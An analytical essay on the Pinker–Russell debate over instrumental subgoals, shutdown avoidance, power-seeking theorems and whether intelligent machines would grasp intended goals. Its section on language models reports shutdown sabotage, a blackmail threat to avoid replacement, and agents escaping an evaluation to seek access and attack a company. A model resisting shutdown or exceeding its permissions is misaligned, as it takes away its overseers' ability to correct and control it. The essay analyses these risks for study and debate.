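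Omohundro doubted that simply blocking the drives would work. He said in the talk that a sufficiently powerful system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. For example, if engineers made it averse to modifying its own code, it might build other programs to do the modified computations. Similarly, a penalty for pressing the button would discourage the coffee robot from pressing it, but not from stopping the human in other ways.

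### The iPhone and the bee

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Pinker raised this argument before Russell mentioned it. As he described it, any intelligent system given a goal must "maximize its own survival at all costs", because it can't achieve the goal if it doesn't exist. He called this fallacious and gave two counterexamples.

One of Pinker's examples was his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run out. He said a manufacturer could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its power ran low, but "We wouldn't buy one." The phone is a good counterexample to the claim that every complex system works to keep itself going. It is weak evidence about Russell's coffee robot, though, because the phone doesn't plan. It can't compare a future in which it is dry with one in which it is wet and pick the one that serves its goal better.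 Pinker's point about buyers is stronger, since companies do have a reason to remove behavior that annoys customers. But customers would also pay for a machine that gets around obstacles to its task, and a person trying to switch it off is such an obstacle.

His other example was the honeybee, which loses its barbed stinger and dies when it stings. Pinker explained that the bee sacrifices itself because it is programmed to maximize the colony's survival, not its own. This time the system does have something like a goal, and its death advances that goal. The theory of instrumental subgoals predicts this, because if survival is only a means, a system will give it up whenever dying serves the end better. Omohundro had counted insect hives among the systems his argument covers, and a hive protects itself partly through bees that die.

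The bee example isn't reassuring when applied to machines. Suppose a program let engineers delete it after copying itself elsewhere, and the copy carried on with the same task. Like the bee, the program would show no attachment to its own existence. The engineers would still have failed, because they wanted to stop the task.

Pinker's examples refute the statement he was attacking, that "by definition an intelligent system has to maximize its own power or survivability." Russell had come close to saying this. He told Vanity Fair that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence, but a machine has no such reason if its goal is to shut down or if it can leave the rest of the job to somebody else. The defensible claim is that a machine able to plan has a reason to stay on when its goal depends on its staying on. That reason is only as strong as the contribution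 that staying on makes to the goal, so the claim does not imply that the machine must preserve itself "at all costs."

On the podcast, Russell did not discuss the phone or the bee. He said that the problem did not come from "any will to dominance." Citing Omohundro, he said that a superoptimizer, his term for a system extremely good at achieving its objective, would try to maximize its computing power and other useful resources, whatever finite list of goals it had.

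### LeCun, Zador and Russell in 2019

Most of these points had already come up in a public Facebook discussion in October 2019, which began when LeCun posted *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his article with Zador. They argued that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do." On this view, a machine would seek to dominate only if somebody built that drive in. Later in the discussion, LeCun wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such."

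Russell replied with the coffee model. His agent has no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct, but its best move is still to disable the human. He concluded that saying "there's no need to put those emotions in" did not answer the people who were worried.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines yet gave them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes. He also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, so its owner can turn it off. That is true and useful for errands, but it doesn't help before the coffee arrives, and jobs such as running a power grid never end.

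LeCun's most important proposal was that people should always be able to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaves. He expected this to be much easier than correcting humans, because people can modify a machine's objective directly but have to shape one another through education and laws. People should have this ability, and nobody in the discussion disagreed. But the proposal assumes that the machine won't interfere with the modification, and Omohundro's argument about goal preservation casts doubt on that. The assumption is safe for a machine too weak to interfere, and it was safe in practice in 2019 because, as LeCun remarked, essentially no AI system was autonomous then.

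Zador asked why disabling the human should count as optimal. He wrote that attacking people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because they may retaliate or may have built other robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot, he added, could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button is the optimal solution in the model he had defined, and that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off.

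Zador showed that c could be large, so the toy model can't establish that real robots would attack people. But with his force field, he conceded the claim that matters for Russell's argument, because nobody can correct the objective of a machine inside one, even though the machine has no wish to dominate anybody.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and he cited as evidence the lack of domination behavior in non-social animals such as orangutans. The coffee arithmetic supports his claim up to a point, because the robot's incentive to press the button is no larger than p. But that incentive grows with the probability of interference, and it is largest when people have seen something wrong and are on their way to the switch. Orangutans are weak evidence here, since an orangutan may have little to gain from dominating others.

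Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, summarized the disagreement during the debate. He thought it came down to whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values, and he considered success possible but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success, and that Russell might not accept the remaining risk. He also interpreted Russell as objecting to LeCun's idea of specialized machines that would neutralize dangerous ones, because the defenders would be armed and could have wrong objectives too.

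### How many goals favor staying on?

Russell had shown that avoiding shutdown can be optimal for one objective in one small world, and Zador had replied that such cases might be vanishingly rare. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* found good points on both sides but also that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Instead of arguing from examples, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about how common the cases are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The 2021 version cites the Pinker–Russell podcast and the LeCun–Zador article for the suspicion that such fears merely anthropomorphize AI.

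An agent can have reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody has given it a preference for survival. For example, an agent that cares about the long run might have to settle in one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. It can reach the other nine only by staying on. Assigning ten different rewards to the ten states in every possible order puts the highest reward on shutdown in a tenth of the assignments. In the other nine-tenths, the agent does best by staying on, because the highest reward is in a state it can't reach once it is shut down.

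Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and settle there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

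Their main results compare two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. Suppose staying on gives the agent a copy of every option that shutting down would, plus others. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states favor staying on as favor shutting down. The model contains no human traits, so the tendency can't come from anthropomorphism.

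The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always acts optimally, which no trained system does. The agent must also value future rewards, because one that values only its next reward gains nothing from having more options later. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale, and they leave extending the theory from optimal behavior to what real systems learn for future work.

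### What the theorems leave open

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting how many reshufflings of its values would make it stay on. He considers an agent that shuts down because it values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most reshufflings of those values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has, so the count is weak evidence of what it will do. The count would matter if a small design mistake were equally likely to produce any reshuffling, but engineers don't choose objectives by assigning values at random.

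Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how the agent's possible states are modeled. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either the danger is remarkably easy to fix, or a sensible agent would treat being in Dreamland as much the same as being off. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, but it undermines the counting argument, because one shutdown state might then be worth as much to the agent as a thousand.

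This is a serious objection to the theorem, but it weakens the coffee robot argument much less. Russell specified one objective rather than counting many, and a robot with that objective wouldn't get the coffee by counting sheep either. Most goals people would give a machine are jobs it can do only while running, so the case for some resistance to shutdown doesn't depend on a claim about randomly chosen goals.

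Thorstad's other objection, about degree, also applies to Russell. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that power would help an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for existential risk depends on that last claim, and Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about agents that accumulate resources at others' expense. Russell could reply that a misspecified objective may leave out exactly the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank. The dispute would then depend on how much engineers leave out and how serious the omissions are, which theorems about power can't settle.

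In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) used standard decision theory to ask what an ideally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found a bias toward preserving its desires, as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted, and another toward choices that leave less to chance. The biases conflict over plans that seek power. There are more such plans, because an early move that opens up later choices can be the start of many different plans, but they are also less predictable. Gallow said he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a particular decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

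*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim is unlikely to predict much, because it's often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This gives some support to Pinker, who doubts that any machine will be in that position, but Russell is worried about machines that are.

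### What language models have done

By 2025, researchers had begun to report language models, the systems behind chatbots, resisting shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Under some instructions, xAI's Grok 4 did so more than 90 percent of the time. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 had threatened blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced.

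People disagree about what these results mean. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed Palisade's early findings to ambiguous instructions, because the resistance disappeared when they told the models that shutdown took priority over the task. If they are right, the models misjudged what people wanted rather than defending a goal against them. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, which discusses OpenAI's earlier model o1, treats shutdown resistance as one of several basic drives that theorists predicted and AI systems are beginning to exhibit. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that the theory compares AI too closely with evolved organisms, and that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. This objection applies only to properly designed systems, and Russell is worried about systems given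 the wrong objective.

An incident in July 2026 gave stronger evidence for instrumental subgoals in general, though it did not test shutdown. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access in case it was useful, without any specific plan for it. Some agents also gave up their own working environments to pass information to others.

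## How far did Pinker accept the argument in 2020?

On the podcast, Pinker accepted more of Russell's argument than might be expected from his reputation as a skeptic. He agreed that a powerful optimizer with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, but denied that anyone would build one and give it power. Although they spent much of the time arguing about machines, they mainly disagreed about what engineers would do.

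The Future of Life Institute podcast lasts nearly two hours, and the host, Lucas Perry, asked about existential risk only after about 70 minutes on the history of AI, the human mind, and AI's benefits and nearer-term harms. The Institute edited the transcript for style and clarity, so any single word in it is weak evidence of what a speaker said.

### The argument in order

Pinker spoke first and said that much of the talk about superintelligence would make just as much sense if it were about magic. He then rejected the will-to-power scenario, the claim that any intelligent system must preserve itself, and the collateral-damage scenario, which he called the more common of the two scenarios. He finished with the downsides of worrying about such things.

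Russell started with the concept of superintelligence. He agreed that there is no single scale of intelligence but said his argument did not need one. Chimpanzees beat people at remembering strings of digits, yet they still don't stand much of a chance against us. To explain what a more general machine would be, he used the board game Go, where machines already beat people, and listed what makes it easy. The player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, chooses among a couple of hundred legal moves and finishes after a couple of hundred turns. A person in the real world has some 600 muscles, can move each perhaps ten times a second, and makes plans that run for years. If researchers can relax Go's restrictions one after another and keep the quality of play, they will have a machine that makes better decisions than people in the real world. Russell was careful to call this "conceivable"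 rather than plausible.

Russell then accused Pinker of "putting up one straw man after another". He thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as people would wish. By that definition an intelligent machine is safe, and the problem becomes how to make one. Russell proposed calling the machine a superoptimizer instead and asking what happens when people give it the wrong objective.

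Pinker replied that nobody was spending heavily on superoptimizers with the power to kidnap people for cancer research. He also denied inventing a straw man, correctly pointing out that he had taken the cancer example from Russell's book. Russell had a fairer complaint about the will-to-power scenario, which he said no serious thinker about existential risk believed. But Pinker had presented that scenario as one of two and spent more time on the other.

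Pinker adopted Russell's new term, "superoptimizer", and said that one with a single goal would be dangerous but also stupid. Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference. He added that he didn't expect AI to destroy humanity. He said that he and Pinker both thought the future would probably be good, but disagreed about how to make sure of it. Russell favored talking openly about how a design could fail, as nuclear engineers do.

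Pinker said he supported that, but he thought a machine that floods a town to control the water level was too far-fetched to be part of ordinary engineering. The two argued again about single goals. Russell then said he doubted that testing could give much confidence in a system more powerful than its testers, and briefly described his alternative, a machine that takes into account its uncertainty about what people want.

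Pinker agreed most directly with this point, but he also made his cleverest counterargument to it. If the world is too complicated for testers to foresee everything a machine might do, he said, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everybody. That works well against the machine in the stories, whose every plan succeeds, but less well against one that is merely very capable, because the testers have to rule out every serious harm and the machine has to find only one. Russell conceded that some fears in the existential-risk community were "nonphysical", such as the fear of a system that predicts a century ahead what a person will say at a particular millisecond. He offered the fossil fuel industry as an example of a superoptimizer that already exists, but Pinker preferred a simpler explanation.

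In his closing statement, Pinker said that most of his assessment of AI agreed with Russell's, and that he did not find the word "existential" helpful. Russell said it was hard to disagree with focusing on reasonable risks. He pointed to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which he thought had already affected billions of people by optimizing the wrong objective. He ended by saying that AI needed the kind of safety work that scientists had done for synthetic biology.

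### What Pinker granted

Pinker made five concessions, each with a qualification.

| What Pinker granted | His words | His qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not settle a system's goals | "two logically independent questions" | Anyone who has to persuade others is pushed toward treating them impartially |
| A superoptimizer with one goal would be dangerous | a "menace" | It would be "self-evidently unintelligent" |
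| AI researchers may need the warning | "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community" | Many of the examples are far from any reasonable failure |
| Engineers should look for ways a system could fail | "you try to anticipate the failure modes" | Speculating about how the human species might end is a different activity |
| Russell's problem is real for one way of building AI | "Well, yes. Certainly, if" | The AI optimizes one or a few generic goals and may use any means, and is not a tool for a specific problem |

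Pinker's remark about common sense is weaker evidence that he accepted the argument than it seems out of context. A little later he asked whether AI researchers really needed a warning against anything so absurd, so he was probably being at least half sarcastic.

Pinker made his most important concession after Russell said that people could solve the problem only by leaving the framework AI had used for 70 years. Pinker replied "Well, yes," provided that the framework really was one of optimizing generic goals by any means, and he gave "a ranking over possible futures" as an example of such a goal. For most of the conversation he had insisted that the danger came from machines with a single goal. But Russell thinks a long list of goals turns into a ranking of futures, so Pinker's condition seems to cover machines with many goals too. He may not have meant to concede that much. If he did,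 his remaining objection was that people wouldn't give such a machine the power to act by any means.

Pinker also did not dispute Russell's central claim that a strong optimizer tends to push variables left out of its objective to extreme values. He did not take up Russell's invitation to write out an objective that omits nothing. He accepted that such a machine would do harm if people built and empowered it, but denied that they would.

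This position is consistent. Somebody can agree that a chalk bridge would collapse and still see no need for a campaign against chalk bridges if nobody is building one. Russell replied, in effect, that the industry was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI systems built according to the standard model. He thought it reasonable to point out how that design would fail before anyone made it much more powerful.

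Pinker's denial is harder to sustain because of a comment he made earlier in the podcast. Russell had mentioned an Amazon hiring algorithm that rejected résumés because of a word indicating that the applicant was a woman. Pinker commented that when a system reproduces past inequities, the problem isn't a lack of intelligence but that "we've given it the wrong goal." That is Russell's diagnosis, and Pinker applied it to a real system from a rich company with many good engineers. The damage was limited because the algorithm could only sort résumés. But if capable people do give machines the wrong goal, Pinker can't rely on their common sense alone. He must also assume that they will limit the machine's power or notice the mistake in time.

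### What Russell granted

Russell's concessions were about likelihood and timing. Speaking as a forecaster, he said he did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings. If people then couldn't work out how to prevent the danger, he thought they would probably either severely restrict further development or find a way to make AI provably safe.

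Russell also expected superintelligence later than most of his colleagues did. He said most experts expected it around the middle of the century, with researchers in China guessing about 20 years and those in the United States and Europe about 40. He was "reasonably confident" only that it would come by the end of the century. He said it would first require major breakthroughs, and nobody could predict when those would happen.

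None of this contradicts Russell's argument, which is about what a certain kind of machine would do, not whether people will let it. But he expected people to be safe only because they would see the warnings and act on them, and they are less likely to do that if respected intellectuals tell them there is no danger. Pinker's optimism doesn't depend on any effort beyond what engineers make anyway. This is why the two could make fairly similar forecasts yet disagree sharply about whether the subject deserved attention.

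Both also thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, would not produce general intelligence by itself. Russell gave it perhaps another decade of progress, after which the field would "hit a wall" unless it brought back older ideas about knowledge and reasoning. He said he just smiled when people proposed surpassing human intelligence by making the networks a thousand times bigger. Pinker thought the field had already hit the wall in some ways. As evidence, he described asking for nearby fast food restaurants other than McDonald's and getting a list of McDonald's.

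Russell and Pinker underestimated how far AI would advance, at least in language. In a December 2023 Quillette interview, *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, Pinker said that ChatGPT could tell "Tex is eager to please" from "Tex is easy to please", and admitted he would have thought it unlikely that training on examples could achieve this. The mistake matters more for Pinker's case than for Russell's, because Russell's argument doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives, while Pinker had been reassuring readers since 2015 that slow progress would leave time for precautions.

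### What they left open

Russell and Pinker never agreed on whether a superoptimizer would count as intelligent. Pinker accepts Hume's view that a goal is neither intelligent nor stupid, which makes it odd to call a machine unintelligent because it pursues only one goal. He can hold both views if he defines intelligence to include balancing several goals. But a machine that doesn't meet that definition may still be able to do a great deal of damage. His point is reassuring only as a prediction that machines too stupid to balance goals will also be too stupid to be powerful. Russell would not grant that. AlphaGo, the Go program they had discussed earlier, is some evidence for his side, because it plays superbly with winning as its only goal. Pinker could point out that AlphaGo is also harmless, since it can only play Go.

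Pinker and Russell made little progress on the main practical question in their dispute, which was whether engineers would put a machine with a wrong objective in charge of anything important. Pinker hoped they agreed that the superoptimizers in the thought experiments were so unintelligent that "no one will actually empower them." Russell disagreed, replying that he was not talking about machines with one goal.

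Pinker's alternative was to build tools for specific problems. He developed the idea two years later in a written debate about language models with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker asked why anyone would care whether the best autonomous driver was also a good babysitter. He expected "just better and better gadgets", and said that no one was using GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, to answer email or write articles or legal briefs. Within a year, people were using GPT-3's successors for all of these tasks.

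Customers do want one system that does many jobs, and Russell was right that much of the value lies in generality. But a chatbot that can write both a poem and a contract still isn't a machine with a generic goal and permission to pursue it by any means. Pinker could therefore be wrong to expect single-purpose gadgets and still be right that people will tightly restrict what general systems may do. However, any customer who wants an assistant to do a complicated job unsupervised has a reason to loosen those restrictions.

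The argument over "existential" was partly about words and partly about substance. Pinker thought the adjective turned ordinary safety engineering into speculation about human extinction. In his closing statement, Russell asked whether the money going into AI would produce systems with "potentially global consequences" and said it was self-evident that it could, but he didn't defend the word "existential". His example of social media supports this weaker claim. A badly chosen objective can affect billions of people without threatening to kill them all. Concluding that it could kill them all requires the further premises about power and resistance to correction that Pinker rejected.

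Pinker also feared that clever people were using up a limited "worry budget" on exotic scenarios while climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease got too little attention. He blamed a style of reasoning that multiplies a minuscule probability by the loss of all future generations. The same reasoning, he said, could justify precautions against "toxic killer gerbils". Russell asked whether Pinker wouldn't want to raise the question if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils. This is a good answer, because Russell had not appealed to minuscule probabilities. It doesn't settle how many researchers should work on the problem, though, and neither of them proposed a number.

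### Pinker after 2020

In the 2022 exchange, Pinker returned to the alpha-male formulation only in passing, as one example of a bad extrapolation from people to machines. He applied "worst of all" to the standard scenario in which a future AI receives "some preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer. He was still answering the single-goal version two years after Russell had called it a red herring. Yet he now defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, and explained that "attain a goal" was shorthand for optimizing several goals, "since different goals trade off". This is close to Russell's ranking of futures, because a machine that trades goals off against each other needs a way to decide which combination is better.

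Pinker spent more of the exchange on whether a superintelligent machine is possible. Aaronson argued that it must be possible in principle, since a computer could simulate Einstein's brain and run it a thousand times faster. Pinker answered that the extra speed would barely help, because the search through all possible theories is so vast and because laboratory experiments and clinical trials would take as long as they do now. Aaronson objected that a simulated Einstein would also have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, but waiting for data would slow a machine's discoveries in physics or medicine more than it would limit what the machine could do with knowledge people already have.

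In the later Quillette interview, Pinker repeated that a machine that eliminates cancer by exterminating people would be "artificially stupid", but added that one might get this kind of stupidity from a single network trained to achieve a given goal, "which is the style of AI in deep-learning networks." He said people worry about unforeseen and harmful solutions because nobody can tell from the network's billions of connections how it has learned to reach its goal.

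In 2020 Pinker had said that no human artifact relentlessly pursued a single goal. Three years later he allowed that the dominant way of building AI might produce a system that did. He was not alarmed, because he expected hybrid systems with explicit goals and constraints, so that people could look inside and "tell them what not to do". Russell would say that a list of things not to do would also be incomplete. But Pinker had moved noticeably toward Russell on whether the failure could arise from the technology that companies actually use.

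Six months later Pinker sounded the way he had in 2018. In The Singju Post's *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), a transcript of a June interview for the podcast *Honestly*, he called the cancer scenario "double idiocy" because the machine would be an idiot and the engineer who built it a bigger one. He also repeated the alpha-male argument, with a version of his 2015 joke about women, and said the way to make AI safe was to keep such systems away from the power grid. He said of a designed system that "It wants what we tell it to want." He meant this as reassurance, but Russell's King Midas example treats the same fact as the danger, since we may tell the system to want the wrong thing.

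The subject came up again in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, challenged Pinker to a public debate. One of his complaints was that Pinker had spread the idea that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate and denied attacking Alexander personally. He stood by his view that most of the "doomer scenarios" were preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser". Russell had told him in 2020 that nobody offered the paperclip machine as a forecast.

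The letter also repeated Pinker's case that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate upward. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass people. He wrote that he needed nothing more philosophical than that, and accused Pinker of having doubted at each stage since 2019 that AI would get any better. His reply is close to what Russell had said about chimpanzees. It is a fair answer to doubts about capability, but it has no bearing on what the more capable machine will be trying to do.

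*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay published in November, opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have aligned it with human values, and eventually kills nearly everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment". This is a harder target for Pinker than his previous one, because the AI's motive is much closer to Russell's argument than to the story of the dodo. According to its subtitle, the essay explains "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", a distinction Pinker had also drawn in his closing statement in 2020. Four days later, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced a podcast interview with Pinker by raising the older question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

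### Russell after 2020

Russell sounded more alarmed before he met Pinker than he did on the podcast. According to California magazine's *Will AI Be Humanity’s Last Act?*, which introduces a later interview with him, he had once told a lecture audience that achieving general AI would be the biggest event in human history and "perhaps the last". By 2022 he was writing that a highly competent machine and imperfectly stated preferences were enough to ensure catastrophe. In March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

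Russell's public position has clearly become more urgent since 2020. It is harder to tell whether he now thinks extinction is more likely. He gave Pinker no probability to compare with, and the lecture and the 2022 essay describe what could follow if people build such a machine, while on the podcast he was guessing whether they would let it happen. Strong restrictions on further development were one of the reasons he gave Pinker for expecting things to turn out well, so even the call for a pause fits what he said then.

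## Would an intelligent machine know what people meant?

Pinker claims that the collateral-damage scenario refutes itself for two reasons. He thinks engineers would never hand control of the planet to an untested machine, and that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand that nobody wanted the town flooded. If he is right about the machine, and it would act on what it understood, Russell's argument fails even when the engineers are careless, because the machine would make up for their mistake.

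### The brilliant idiot

Pinker made this claim most forcefully in the 2018 excerpt in Popular Science. He wrote that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence," not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He said the same about working out what a speaker means in context. He added that only in a television comedy like *Get Smart* does a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it with a pistol. A machine that regulates a dam by drowning a town would make the same kind of mistake.

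The argument is stronger when one considers what the machine in these stories has to know. To rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars, it would need to know how brains work, what people enjoy and how they would try to stop it. A machine that knew all this would almost certainly notice that people who ask for happiness don't mean that they want to live in jars. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who similarly argues that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it without understanding the problems it was causing them.

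The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) went further in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a New York Times reply to Russell's book and to an op-ed he had written for the same newspaper. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate control system that has the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that this machine was supposed to surpass people in general wisdom and social skills, yet it lacked common sense.

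In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose reasoning can't easily be separated from its emotions, desires and sense of self. She expects the same of any generally intelligent machine. Engineers won't be able to insert the machine's objectives, which will develop with the rest of its intelligence because it is embedded in human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgment, "without which general intelligence cannot exist," she says, will then temper how it pursues those objectives.

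Mitchell admits that she can't prove this. Her main support is a passage from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which he asks whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answers "perhaps not". People can't directly use their neurons to add up a grocery bill, and Hofstadter suggested that a thinking program might likewise have no direct access to the circuits it runs on. He may be right, but this makes little practical difference, because a language model can write a short program, run it and read the answer. It can therefore combine broad knowledge with a computer's speed and precision in the way Mitchell doubted. She restated her doubt in a later paper, *Why AI is harder than we think*, where she also argues that human thinking depends on the rest of the nervous system as well as the brain.

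Pinker and Mitchell reach the same conclusion about Russell's stories from conflicting premises. Pinker holds that goals are separate from intelligence, so he sees no reason for a brilliant machine to want power. Mitchell holds that goals develop together with intelligence. If she is right, a machine that absorbs common sense from human culture might also absorb some human ambition, which would undermine Pinker's reply to the will-to-power scenario.

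Russell disputes the idea that intelligence brings the right goals with it. He says that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The example shows that one kind of skill can improve without changing the goal. It doesn't refute Mitchell, because her claim is about general intelligence, and a car that drives well has very little of that.

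### What the machine knows and what it does

Pinker treats two separate questions as one: whether the machine can work out what people meant, and whether that knowledge affects what it does.

Suppose the machine at the dam understands people well. Opening the gates wide would bring the water to exactly the target level but flood the town. Opening them a little would spare the town but leave the water a meter too high. The machine's score is minus the error in meters, so the first option scores 0 and the second scores −1. The machine predicts with 99.9 percent probability that the flood will horrify its operators, but it opens the gates wide anyway. Its score depends only on the water level, so a more accurate prediction of their reaction wouldn't change its choice.

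An engineer can include this prediction in the score by also subtracting *w* times the probability that the operators will object. If nobody would object to the gentler plan, the flood now scores −0.999*w* and the gentler plan still scores −1, so the machine spares the town if *w* is greater than about 1.001. Without that term, the prediction can still affect the machine's choice if the operators are likely to shut the gates, because the machine then has a reason to act before they notice. So a better understanding of people makes the machine safer if its score counts their objections, but may make it more dangerous if it only helps the machine avoid interference.

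This is essentially Russell's reply to Brooks. He argues that if the best plan for achieving the goals people set causes them problems, the goals must have left out something those people value. The machine may well know about the problems, but it has no reason to avoid them: "They are none of its concern." This follows for any machine that acts on a fixed objective and uses what it learns about people to pursue that objective. Brooks could still deny that intelligent machines will work that way.

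People who worry about AI had also considered a machine that understands what its makers want but keeps pursuing its goal anyway. The forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* covers the dopamine drip scenario, which Pinker also mocks. One participant explains how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the best-known people warning of extinction, pictures it. The machine would understand the protests and recognize that its programmers now considered the goal a mistake, but it would not change its behavior, because nobody had built it to do what its programmers wanted.

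The dam example also shows the weakness in Pinker's point about conflicting goals. Skill at balancing goals can't help the town unless the town's safety is one of the goals, and a machine whose only goal is to control the water level has no conflict to resolve. This is why Russell complained on the Future of Life Institute podcast that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine behaves as people would wish. If Pinker defines the word that way, he can't infer that a machine is intelligent from its skill at planning or engineering.

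Russell's comparison with Moore's attack on maximizing pleasure makes the same point. If defining the good as maximizing pleasure leads someone to a repugnant conclusion, the fault lies in the definition, and the person hasn't misread it. The flooded town likewise tests the objective "keep the water at this level", which fails however well the machine understands its operators.

Pinker's point about reading a speaker's intention is harder to dismiss. A machine has to interpret an instruction in ordinary language before it has an objective to act on. If its interpretation includes what the speaker left unsaid, and it acts on that interpretation, nobody has to write a complete list of human values, which Russell thinks is impossible.

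### Two senses of intelligence

Some philosophers have tried to show that the case for existential risk depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce that case to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

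They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns *general intelligence*, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about what is worth doing. The premise about goals concerns *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

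They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the argument has a problem, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. A machine that greatly exceeded people in every intellectual respect should be able to do this too, so it is no longer clear that such a machine could have just any goal.

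If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the argument has a problem, because a purely instrumental machine seems harmless. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person but threatens nobody, because it takes nothing beyond the board into account. To become dangerous like the chess robot in Omohundro's story, a program would have to start taking into account its electricity supply and the people who might unplug it. Müller and Cannon call this widening the *frame*, meaning the range of things the machine treats as relevant to its problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war.

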